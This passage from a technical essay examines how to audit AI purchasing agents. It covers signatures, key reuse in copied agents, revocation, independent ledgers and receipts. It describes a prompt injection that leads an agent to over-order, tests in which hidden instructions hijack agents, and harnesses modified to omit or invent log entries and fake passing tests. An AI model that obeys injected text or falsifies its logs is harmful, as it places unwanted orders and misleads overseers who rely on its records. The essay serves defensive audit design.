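The machine that runs the agent also reports which model it used, so a dishonest cloud operator could report the approved model while running a cheaper one. Special hardware could make such lies harder, but the prototype doesn't use it. The prototype's log entries also leave out the hash of the prompt, so an auditor six months later would see the recorded model but not the instructions it had.

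### Valid signatures from a hijacked agent

Even perfect attestation would not show that the agent did what the employee wanted. Suppose the supplier's reply at 09:13 had contained a hidden instruction to order 4,000 seals. If the agent followed it, the approved model with the approved prompt would place the order. The signing program would then produce a genuine signature with the right key, because it only processes the bytes it receives.

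Surapani and colleagues treat such prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks an intermediary into misusing its authority. They recommend asking whose authority an action exercises as well as which credential it uses. Here the credential belongs to the firm, but the idea of ordering 4,000 came from the supplier.

Identity checks helped little in tests by Nguyen and Husain, who hid an instruction in a student's notes telling the agent to output an attacker's code word. About 51% of attacks failed with no defences and 52% with all defences on, a difference well within the noise. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

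A spending limit would reduce the damage without preventing the attack. Hidden text could still cause the agent to buy 400 useless seals, since that order is within its €5,000 limit. An auditor could find the instruction afterwards if the signed log includes a hash of the supplier's reply and somebody has kept the text. If the employee made an ordinary mistake, such as typing one zero too many, the signature would be equally valid. Whether the firm must pay in either case depends on contract law.

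### When an agent is copied

Operators pause agents, restore them from snapshots and run several copies at once, which nobody can do with an employee. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a system that can return an agent to an earlier state, or split it into many copies, within milliseconds. A restored agent continues from the instruction after the snapshot, with no sign that it was restored. The system is meant for searching through alternatives and for training, but an operator could use similar tools on agents that place real orders.

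Copying an agent makes its actions harder to attribute, whatever kind of key it uses. If somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen. The supplier may not care, provided the firm takes responsibility for all of them, but to find the fault, the firm needs to know which copy ordered the seals.

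With EdDSA, two copies can safely sign different messages with the same key. With single-use keys, doing so could let an outsider forge others.

Copying an agent with a DSig signer inside it is dangerous because DSig uses one seed for all its keys, though Aguilera and colleagues don't discuss this case. If the operator copies the purchasing agent at 10:09, when the next unused key is number 37, one copy could sign the order for 400 seals with key 37 while the other uses the same key to sign a request for a quote on 4,000.

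If the supplier receives both messages, it may be able to forge an order for 4,000. The forgery would include a genuine Merkle proof and a genuine EdDSA signature on the batch of keys, so it would pass every check. The problem continues after the copies use up their stored keys, because both compute the next ones from the same seed.

If the copies write to different companies, neither company has both signatures. But a shared or public log would contain both, so publishing signed entries could make the forgery possible.

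Reuse also weakens genuine signatures. A dishonest firm could copy its signer on purpose, order 4,000 seals and later claim that the supplier had forged the order from two other messages. The auditor could not tell cryptographically who was lying.

Pausing an agent is safe for its keys as long as only one copy resumes, but restoring a snapshot is unsafe even if only one copy ever runs at a time, because the agent can reuse keys. For example, if the agent signs a message with key 37 and the operator then restores a snapshot taken at 10:09, before that signature, the agent will use key 37 again. DSig draws a new seed when it restarts, but that doesn't help here because a restored program continues from the middle of its run without restarting.

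### What NIST requires

NIST allows only hardware modules with strong physical protection to make keys and signatures for LMS and XMSS, the hash-based schemes that keep a record of used keys. The modules must not export the private key, even in encrypted form. For each signature, the module must advance its counter to the next key and save the new value permanently before it releases the signature or accepts another request.

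The order of these steps matters because many operating systems report a file as saved while its data is still in temporary memory. If the power fails after the module releases a signature but before the counter reaches permanent storage, the module may use the same key again.

These rules don't cover DSig, but it would break them because it signs in ordinary software and keeps its seed in memory. A counter on disk might not protect a copied signer either, since a snapshot of a whole virtual machine usually includes the disk.

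The ban on exporting keys makes backups difficult. NIST's web page *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*, last updated in April 2025, announced work on a revision that would allow export with safeguards. The revision was still in preparation in April 2026, according to ICMC's conference listing *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026).

### Keeping copies from sharing keys

An operator could require each copy of an agent to discard its stored keys, draw a new seed from hardware randomness and have a new batch of keys signed before it acts. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends treating every copied agent as a distinct instance with its own identifier. If each copy also had its own certificate, the auditor could tell the copies apart.

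But the signer first has to find out that it has been copied. It could check before every signature, but if the operator copied it just after a check, both copies would sign with the same key. The software that makes copies should therefore keep each copy from signing until it has a new seed.

Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues describe a related method for LMS and XMSS in *Hash-Based Signatures: State and Backup Management* (2026), an IETF document. The operator divides the keys under one public key into sectors, each with its own random seed, and gives every device a different sector. The devices don't have to coordinate, and a thief who steals one sector's seed can't sign with keys from the others. But the operator has to create the sectors in advance, which is awkward when the number of agents grows with the workload.

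A signing service outside the agent is a simpler solution. All the copies send their messages to the service, which signs with each single-use key only once and can record which copy requested each signature. A hijacked agent could still request a signature on a bad order, but it couldn't steal the key. The extra network trip would hardly delay an agent, but the operator must never copy or roll back the service.

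Hardware gives stronger protection because it can contain a counter that never goes backwards. Sie recommends such a counter for farm cameras and similar devices, along with skipping some keys each time the device starts and never copying the key material. Wiggers and colleagues think that many systems can meet the requirements for these schemes only with purpose-built hardware, but such hardware would probably be too slow for the services DSig was designed for.

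An auditor can also look for reused keys. With LMS and XMSS, each signature contains the number of its key, so anyone with all the signatures can find a repeated number. In DSig, the auditor could look for two different messages whose signatures verify under the same public key. Finding reuse would show that forgery had become possible, but not which messages, if any, were forged.

ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, needs a number that the signer never repeats, because a repeated one can reveal the private key. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) warns that copied virtual machines can produce duplicates of such numbers. Most agents can avoid this problem by using EdDSA, the other common elliptic-curve scheme, which computes its number from the key and the message, so different messages get different numbers.

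### Revocation and the time of signing

When someone steals a key, its owner has to revoke it by telling everyone to stop accepting it. NIST says revocation is arguably even more important for single-use keys, because accidental reuse can also expose them, but warns that revoking keys quickly and reliably is hard. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation keeps its own list of revoked identities. Their system cannot detect a theft by itself, and they tested only the revocation of a whole partner organisation. In Racioppi's design, the gateway blocks all actions if its revocation list is older than a set limit, which is safer but could stop legitimate agents during a network failure.

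After a key is revoked, the auditor must decide which of its older signatures to accept. Rejecting them all would discard the evidence for every honest order the firm had signed with that key. Accepting those dated before the revocation would be unsafe if the signer supplied the date, because a thief who stole the key in June could sign an order for 4,000 seals and backdate it to the morning of the purchase in January.

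A thief who has the signing key can write any date into a receipt but can't change when a public log recorded it, so *Notarized Agents* relies on the log's time. A verifier rejects a receipt if the log recorded it at or after the time the key was revoked, and otherwise still accepts it.

The same record protects the supplier from a false report of theft. If the log had recorded the signed order on the morning of the purchase, the firm could not disown the order by revoking its key six months later. The firm could still claim that a thief already had the key that morning and nobody had noticed. Signatures made between a key's theft and its revocation remain valid under the rule, so the contract should specify who bears the loss for that period.

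Certificates that expire after a few hours limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they make the auditor even more dependent on trusted time. By the time of the dispute, the agent's certificate would have expired months earlier. The auditor would have to show that it was valid when the agent signed, and the agent's own clock can't prove that.

An outside timestamping service can supply the time without seeing the order. The firm or the supplier sends it a hash, which the service signs together with the current time. Racioppi plans to timestamp batches of log entries this way, eventually through providers whose timestamps EU law presumes to be accurate. A timestamp from 10:15 would prove that the signed order existed by then, but not that the agent signed it at 10:10, because the firm could have prepared the signed order the day before.

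## Does a signed log show everything the agent did?

Neither a signature nor a hash chain reveals an action that the harness never logged, such as reading the €9 quote at 09:20. To find out about it, the auditor would need a record from a source other than the harness.

Agent software rarely keeps an independent record of what the agent did. Dai and colleagues examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found that in all of them only the framework itself wrote the logs. A language model judged each framework by reading its source code, and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. Thirteen frameworks kept no record meant for an audit. The other three kept a log that nothing later overwrites, but an outsider would still have to trust the framework to write it accurately. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no independent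 record. Human annotators did not recheck the verdicts, and the study left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

### False logs that verify

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and made the agent falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a claim, which the model never made, that every test had passed after the change. The chain verified in all 28 runs, and a signature would have too.

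A more worrying fault, which nobody planted, occurs in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. The harness accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified program with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs, and 19 of the runs lost at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, and 14 contained an argument that the harness doesn't accept. The other two are unexplained.

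An auditor who wanted to know whether an agent had tried to delete a database would need to see rejected calls. A log of completed actions could reasonably leave them out, since they don't run, but nothing in these logs suggested that anything was missing. Among 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Reading the log more carefully

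To test whether a careful reader could notice that something was wrong with a log, the team copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one message in each copy. Readers then judged each log on its own, without knowing whether it was an original or an altered copy.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
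| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs. The team chose changes that a strong model could not reliably pick out even with both versions side by side, so clumsier tampering would be easier to notice.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did much better with the invented claim about the tests, which Claude questioned in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11.

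### A ledger outside the harness

Every harness has to call a model and run commands, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. A proxy logged each request to the model and each reply, and the sandbox logged each process the agent started and each file it changed. These entries form a ledger that the harness cannot write to. A program then checks the harness's log against the ledger for messages that were left out, and for messages with no match in the ledger, which were invented or altered.

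For the main test, the team fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5, for 84 runs in total. They then made 66 altered copies of the logs, and the comparison caught 64 of them: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for invented or rewritten messages flagged none of the 84 original logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but missed four other SWE-agent logs that had also lost calls.

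The rules flagged every log when the team compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the lack of false alarms was not simply a result of loose rules. But 84 logs are a small sample, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. In an earlier test on 115 logs, the rules flagged 37 originals until the team added exemptions for text that some harnesses legitimately write themselves. An operator with a new log format will probably need to make similar adjustments.

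A model that knew the rules tried to get 100 false passages past the comparison. None of its 65 passages with new text succeeded. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence, and all passed because the rules checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. After the first 50 attempts, the team wrote a one-line fix, and the fixed version caught all of the next 50.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed the output of a failed test to a pass before sending it to the model. The proxy recorded the false result because it received only what the harness sent. The sandbox had recorded the test program's error exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs. But the sandbox keeps only the exit code, not the output, so its record could not reveal a change that was consistent with that code.

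The proxy typically added 1.2 milliseconds to a model call. That is about 20 times as long as signing, sending and checking a message with EdDSA, but very little compared with the call itself. The ledger takes up 1.08 times as much space as the log it checks. For an average session in the GitHub logs that Richards and colleagues collected, that would be about 109 kB, compared with 2.9 kB for EdDSA signatures on every call. Even so, at the storage price assumed earlier, a ledger for a billion calls would cost about $48 a month.

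### Two histories with the same log

Zhao argues from four premises that no amount of signing can replace a record of this kind. For example, the firm might claim that every order its agent placed that morning was for €5,000 or less.

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it.
2. It may leave out an action, but it never logs one that it did not take.
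3. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't change or forge those records.
4. An auditor's rule must be sound. It may return "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false. Otherwise it returns "undecidable".

The claim is true if the agent placed only the €4,800 order for 400 seals. It is false if the agent also ordered €9,000 of bearings from a second company at 10:40 and the harness did not log that order. The firm's log contains the same seven entries, signatures and links in both cases.

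A rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the history with the bearings and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". For the same reason, no sound rule can certify that every action complied if somebody could add an offending action to the history without changing any independent record.

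Having witnesses for the firm's own log would not reveal the order for bearings. A checkpoint held by an outsider can show that someone later cut entries from the end of the chain, but the order was never in the chain. Similarly, if the only record of a person's approval comes from the agent's side, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything.

The claim is much easier to refute, because the auditor doesn't need a complete log. If the second company produces an order for €9,000 that verifies under the firm's key, and nobody has stolen that key, the claim is false.

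More evidence is needed when the violation is that something is missing. In Zhao's email example, where a person must approve each attachment before it leaves the firm, the mail gateway recorded that a second email was delivered. The agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorisation server had no approval for that email. This refutes the claim that a person approved each attachment, but only if the server's list of approvals is complete. For another email, the verdict was "undecidable" because the firm had lost an hour of the server's log while moving data, and the approval might have been in the lost part.

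The proof is correct, but soundness is a strict standard that allows no chance of a wrong verdict. Financial auditors accept a small chance of error and often check only a sample. A firm whose earlier logs had matched outside records a thousand times would deserve some trust in a log that nobody could cross-check. The premises also leave out invented entries, although Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent a message. Allowing such entries would strengthen the negative result, because more histories would fit the same log. But it would weaken a refutation based only on the agent's own log, because the offending entry might be false.

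### How independent is the second writer?

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the email example, different teams at the same firm run the agent and the gateway. That may satisfy the firm's managers, who mainly want protection against a faulty agent, but the supplier of the pump seals would have no more reason to trust the firm's gateway than the firm's log.

A recorder can fail even if no one has tampered with it. During one of Dai and colleagues' runs, a log with 4.5 million unusual characters crashed both parts of the recorder, and the team had to rebuild the ledger from files on disk. An accurate record can also be too vague to show who acted. Zhao describes a gateway that recorded four emails from the agent's account when the agent's log contained only three. Because people also used the account, the auditor could not tell whether the agent had sent the fourth.

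Every relevant action must also pass through the second writer, because it won't record any that take another route. Dai and colleagues closed off other routes by confining the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in the 84 runs. This is easier for a confined coding task than for a purchasing agent, which needs access to many outside services and may have a second set of credentials from an employee that nobody else knows about.

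A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger, so the team compared it with the model provider's copies of the calls. All 708 calls in the main test matched exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A provider's copy is also less reassuring when the provider runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

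Adding more writers helps if they have different interests, because several of them would then have to collude to give a false account. Several parties involved in the purchase could act as writers.

| Agent's action | Who else could record it |
|---|---|
| Calls the model | The model's provider |
| Orders from the supplier | The supplier, or a gateway on the way |
| Writes to the accounts | The accounts server, or a gateway on the way |
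| Messages the employee | The messaging service, or a gateway on the way |
| Deletes a file on its own machine | A recorder in the operating system or sandbox |

### Recording before the action runs

A gateway can block an agent's requests as well as monitor them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a design in which each request must pass through a gateway outside the model. The gateway checks the request against the agent's permissions and earlier actions. It allows the request only if it passes this check and the surrounding infrastructure also produces evidence of it. In tests on an otherwise idle machine, the permission check took 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests.

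The gateway writes each log entry before sending the order, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave an order without an entry. A crash can still leave an entry for an order that the supplier never received, but that error is easier to resolve, since the auditor can ask the supplier and the gateway can add a second entry when the reply arrives. The drawback is that a full disk or a broken log server stops the agent from working.

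Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the gateway or the evidence store. The design therefore protects against a hijacked agent, but a cloud operator that runs both could still delete an entry. An auditor who doubts the operator needs a record from the other end of the connection.

### Receipts from the other end

Sello, the protocol in *Notarized Agents*, has the receiving service write that record. Each agent carries a token, a signed statement of its permissions, which also contains its owner's public encryption key. If the firm and the supplier used Sello, the order at 10:10 would go as follows:

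1. The supplier checks the signature on the token and takes the firm's encryption key from it.
2. It accepts or refuses the order.
3. It writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the order and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the firm can read it, signs the result with its own key and submits it to a public log.

The firm can later search the log for all receipts that match the token. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. The supplier can submit it to the public log in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. Neither the agent nor the cloud operator can forge a receipt, because neither has the supplier's key.

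A receipt containing the hash of an order for 400 seals would practically settle the dispute in the firm's favour, since the supplier would have signed it. A dishonest supplier could put the hash of an order for 4,000 in the receipt, but that would prove nothing against the firm, which never signed such an order. If the firm checked its receipts every evening, it would notice the mismatch the same day and could object before the seals were shipped.

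Receipts exist only where a service chooses to issue them, and according to Sello's developers, no service had adopted the protocol by May 2026. Services have little reason to adopt it, because they would do the work and the agent's owner would get most of the benefit. *Notarized Agents* suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could pay only services that issue them. The second idea seems more practical for purchases, where the supplier already wants the firm's business.

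Even with wide adoption, Sello would miss any action that involves no participating service. If the agent deleted files on its own machine or read a quote on an ordinary website, there would be no receipt, and the owner could not tell that the agent had done anything. The public log could also leave out receipts, for example by returning ten when it held twenty. Each of the ten would still verify, because a proof that a receipt is in the log does not show that the log returned all of them. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log, or services could submit each receipt to several logs run by different organisations.

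### Logs that check each other

With receipts alone, only the supplier commits itself. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system in which both sides sign, and in which each signature covers the signer's log as well as the message. It predates AI agents and was meant for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives:

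`link_k = Hash(link_{k−1} ‖ number ‖ type ‖ Hash(content))`

The number is the entry's position, and the type states whether the message went out or came in. Applied to the purchase, the exchange has three steps:

1. The firm logs the order and sends it with the entry's number, the previous link, and a signature on the number and the new link.
2. The supplier computes the new link from the order it received and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, it discards the order.
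3. Otherwise the supplier logs the order as received, together with the firm's signature. It then returns an acknowledgement that commits its own log in the same way.

Both companies now hold signed proof of what the other logged. If the firm deleted or changed the order, it could no longer produce a log that led to the link it had signed, and the supplier could prove this to anyone. The supplier could not change the order from 400 to 4,000 either, because its acknowledgement covers an entry with the original order. With EdDSA and SHA-256, the extra data in each direction would be little more than 100 bytes.

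The firm might try to keep one log for the supplier and another for the company that sells bearings. To prevent this, each party forwards the signed links it receives to a group of witnesses that watch the sender, and the witnesses demand one continuous log containing all of those links. The firm could hide the order for bearings from its witnesses only if the bearings company helped.

Haeberlen and colleagues also have the witnesses rerun each computer's software on the logged inputs and compare the results. This works only if the software always does the same thing with the same inputs, and language models often don't. An auditor could treat the model's replies as inputs and rerun only the harness. That would show whether the harness had followed its own rules, but somebody would still have to vouch for the replies.

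The guarantees have limits that would matter for agents. They hold only if, for each participant, either the participant or at least one of its witnesses is honest. The witnesses can't prove that a silent participant is cheating, because its network may be slow, so they can only mark it as suspect until it answers. Two dishonest participants can also hide messages that affect nobody else. Checking everything with certainty limited the system to a few hundred computers, because the traffic grows with the square of their number. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows the system to grow much larger.

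*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies a similar approach to groups of AI agents and robots. Each signed message includes the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on, and each delivery produces a receipt. If somebody deletes the quote that the order for seals cites, the order still contains the quote's hash, so an auditor can tell that a message is missing and who wrote it. Du and Chen prove that deleting evidence against a guilty participant creates visible uncertainty and never clears the participant.

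The proof assumes that the participants influence each other only through the recorded channel. This assumption is reasonable for robots in a factory whose owner controls the network, but much less so for an agent with access to the web. If the agent read a quote on a website and never cited it, for example, that quote would be outside the recorded channel.

### What signing each action adds

A signature that stays in the firm's own log doesn't protect against omissions, but it binds the firm to what the harness recorded. If the harness logged and signed a false statement that it had asked three companies for quotes, and two of them denied being asked, the firm could not blame a later edit by somebody else.

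A signature sent with the action is much more useful. The company that sold the bearings could show the auditor the firm's signed order, even if the firm's log omitted it. The auditor would then know that the log was incomplete and who had left the entry out. If the order were unsigned, the auditor would have only the seller's word. Signing the log in batches doesn't protect the seller in this way, because an order that never enters the log never gets a proof.

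The protection is strongest when the receiver refuses to act without a signature. The databases that Aguilera and colleagues adapted for DSig work this way and log each request with the client's signature. An agent that can reach the accounts only through such a server cannot change them without leaving signed evidence. If the server is honest, its log is the independent record that Zhao's argument requires, at least for changes to the accounts. A dishonest server could still drop a request, so the client should keep a signed acknowledgement, as in the design by Haeberlen and colleagues.

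Zhao recommends that standards require operators to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Who could enforce this depends on the setting. According to Reid and colleagues, controls become harder for an organisation to impose as its agents deal with outsiders. The firm can install a gateway in front of its own agents and make its accounts server reject unsigned writes. A marketplace could require signed orders and receipts from all its members. On the open internet, nobody can make a stranger keep a record, but a supplier that wants to be paid has good reason to keep a signed order. A website that showed the agent a quote of €9 has no such reason, so the firm's own gateway may be the only second writer for actions like that.
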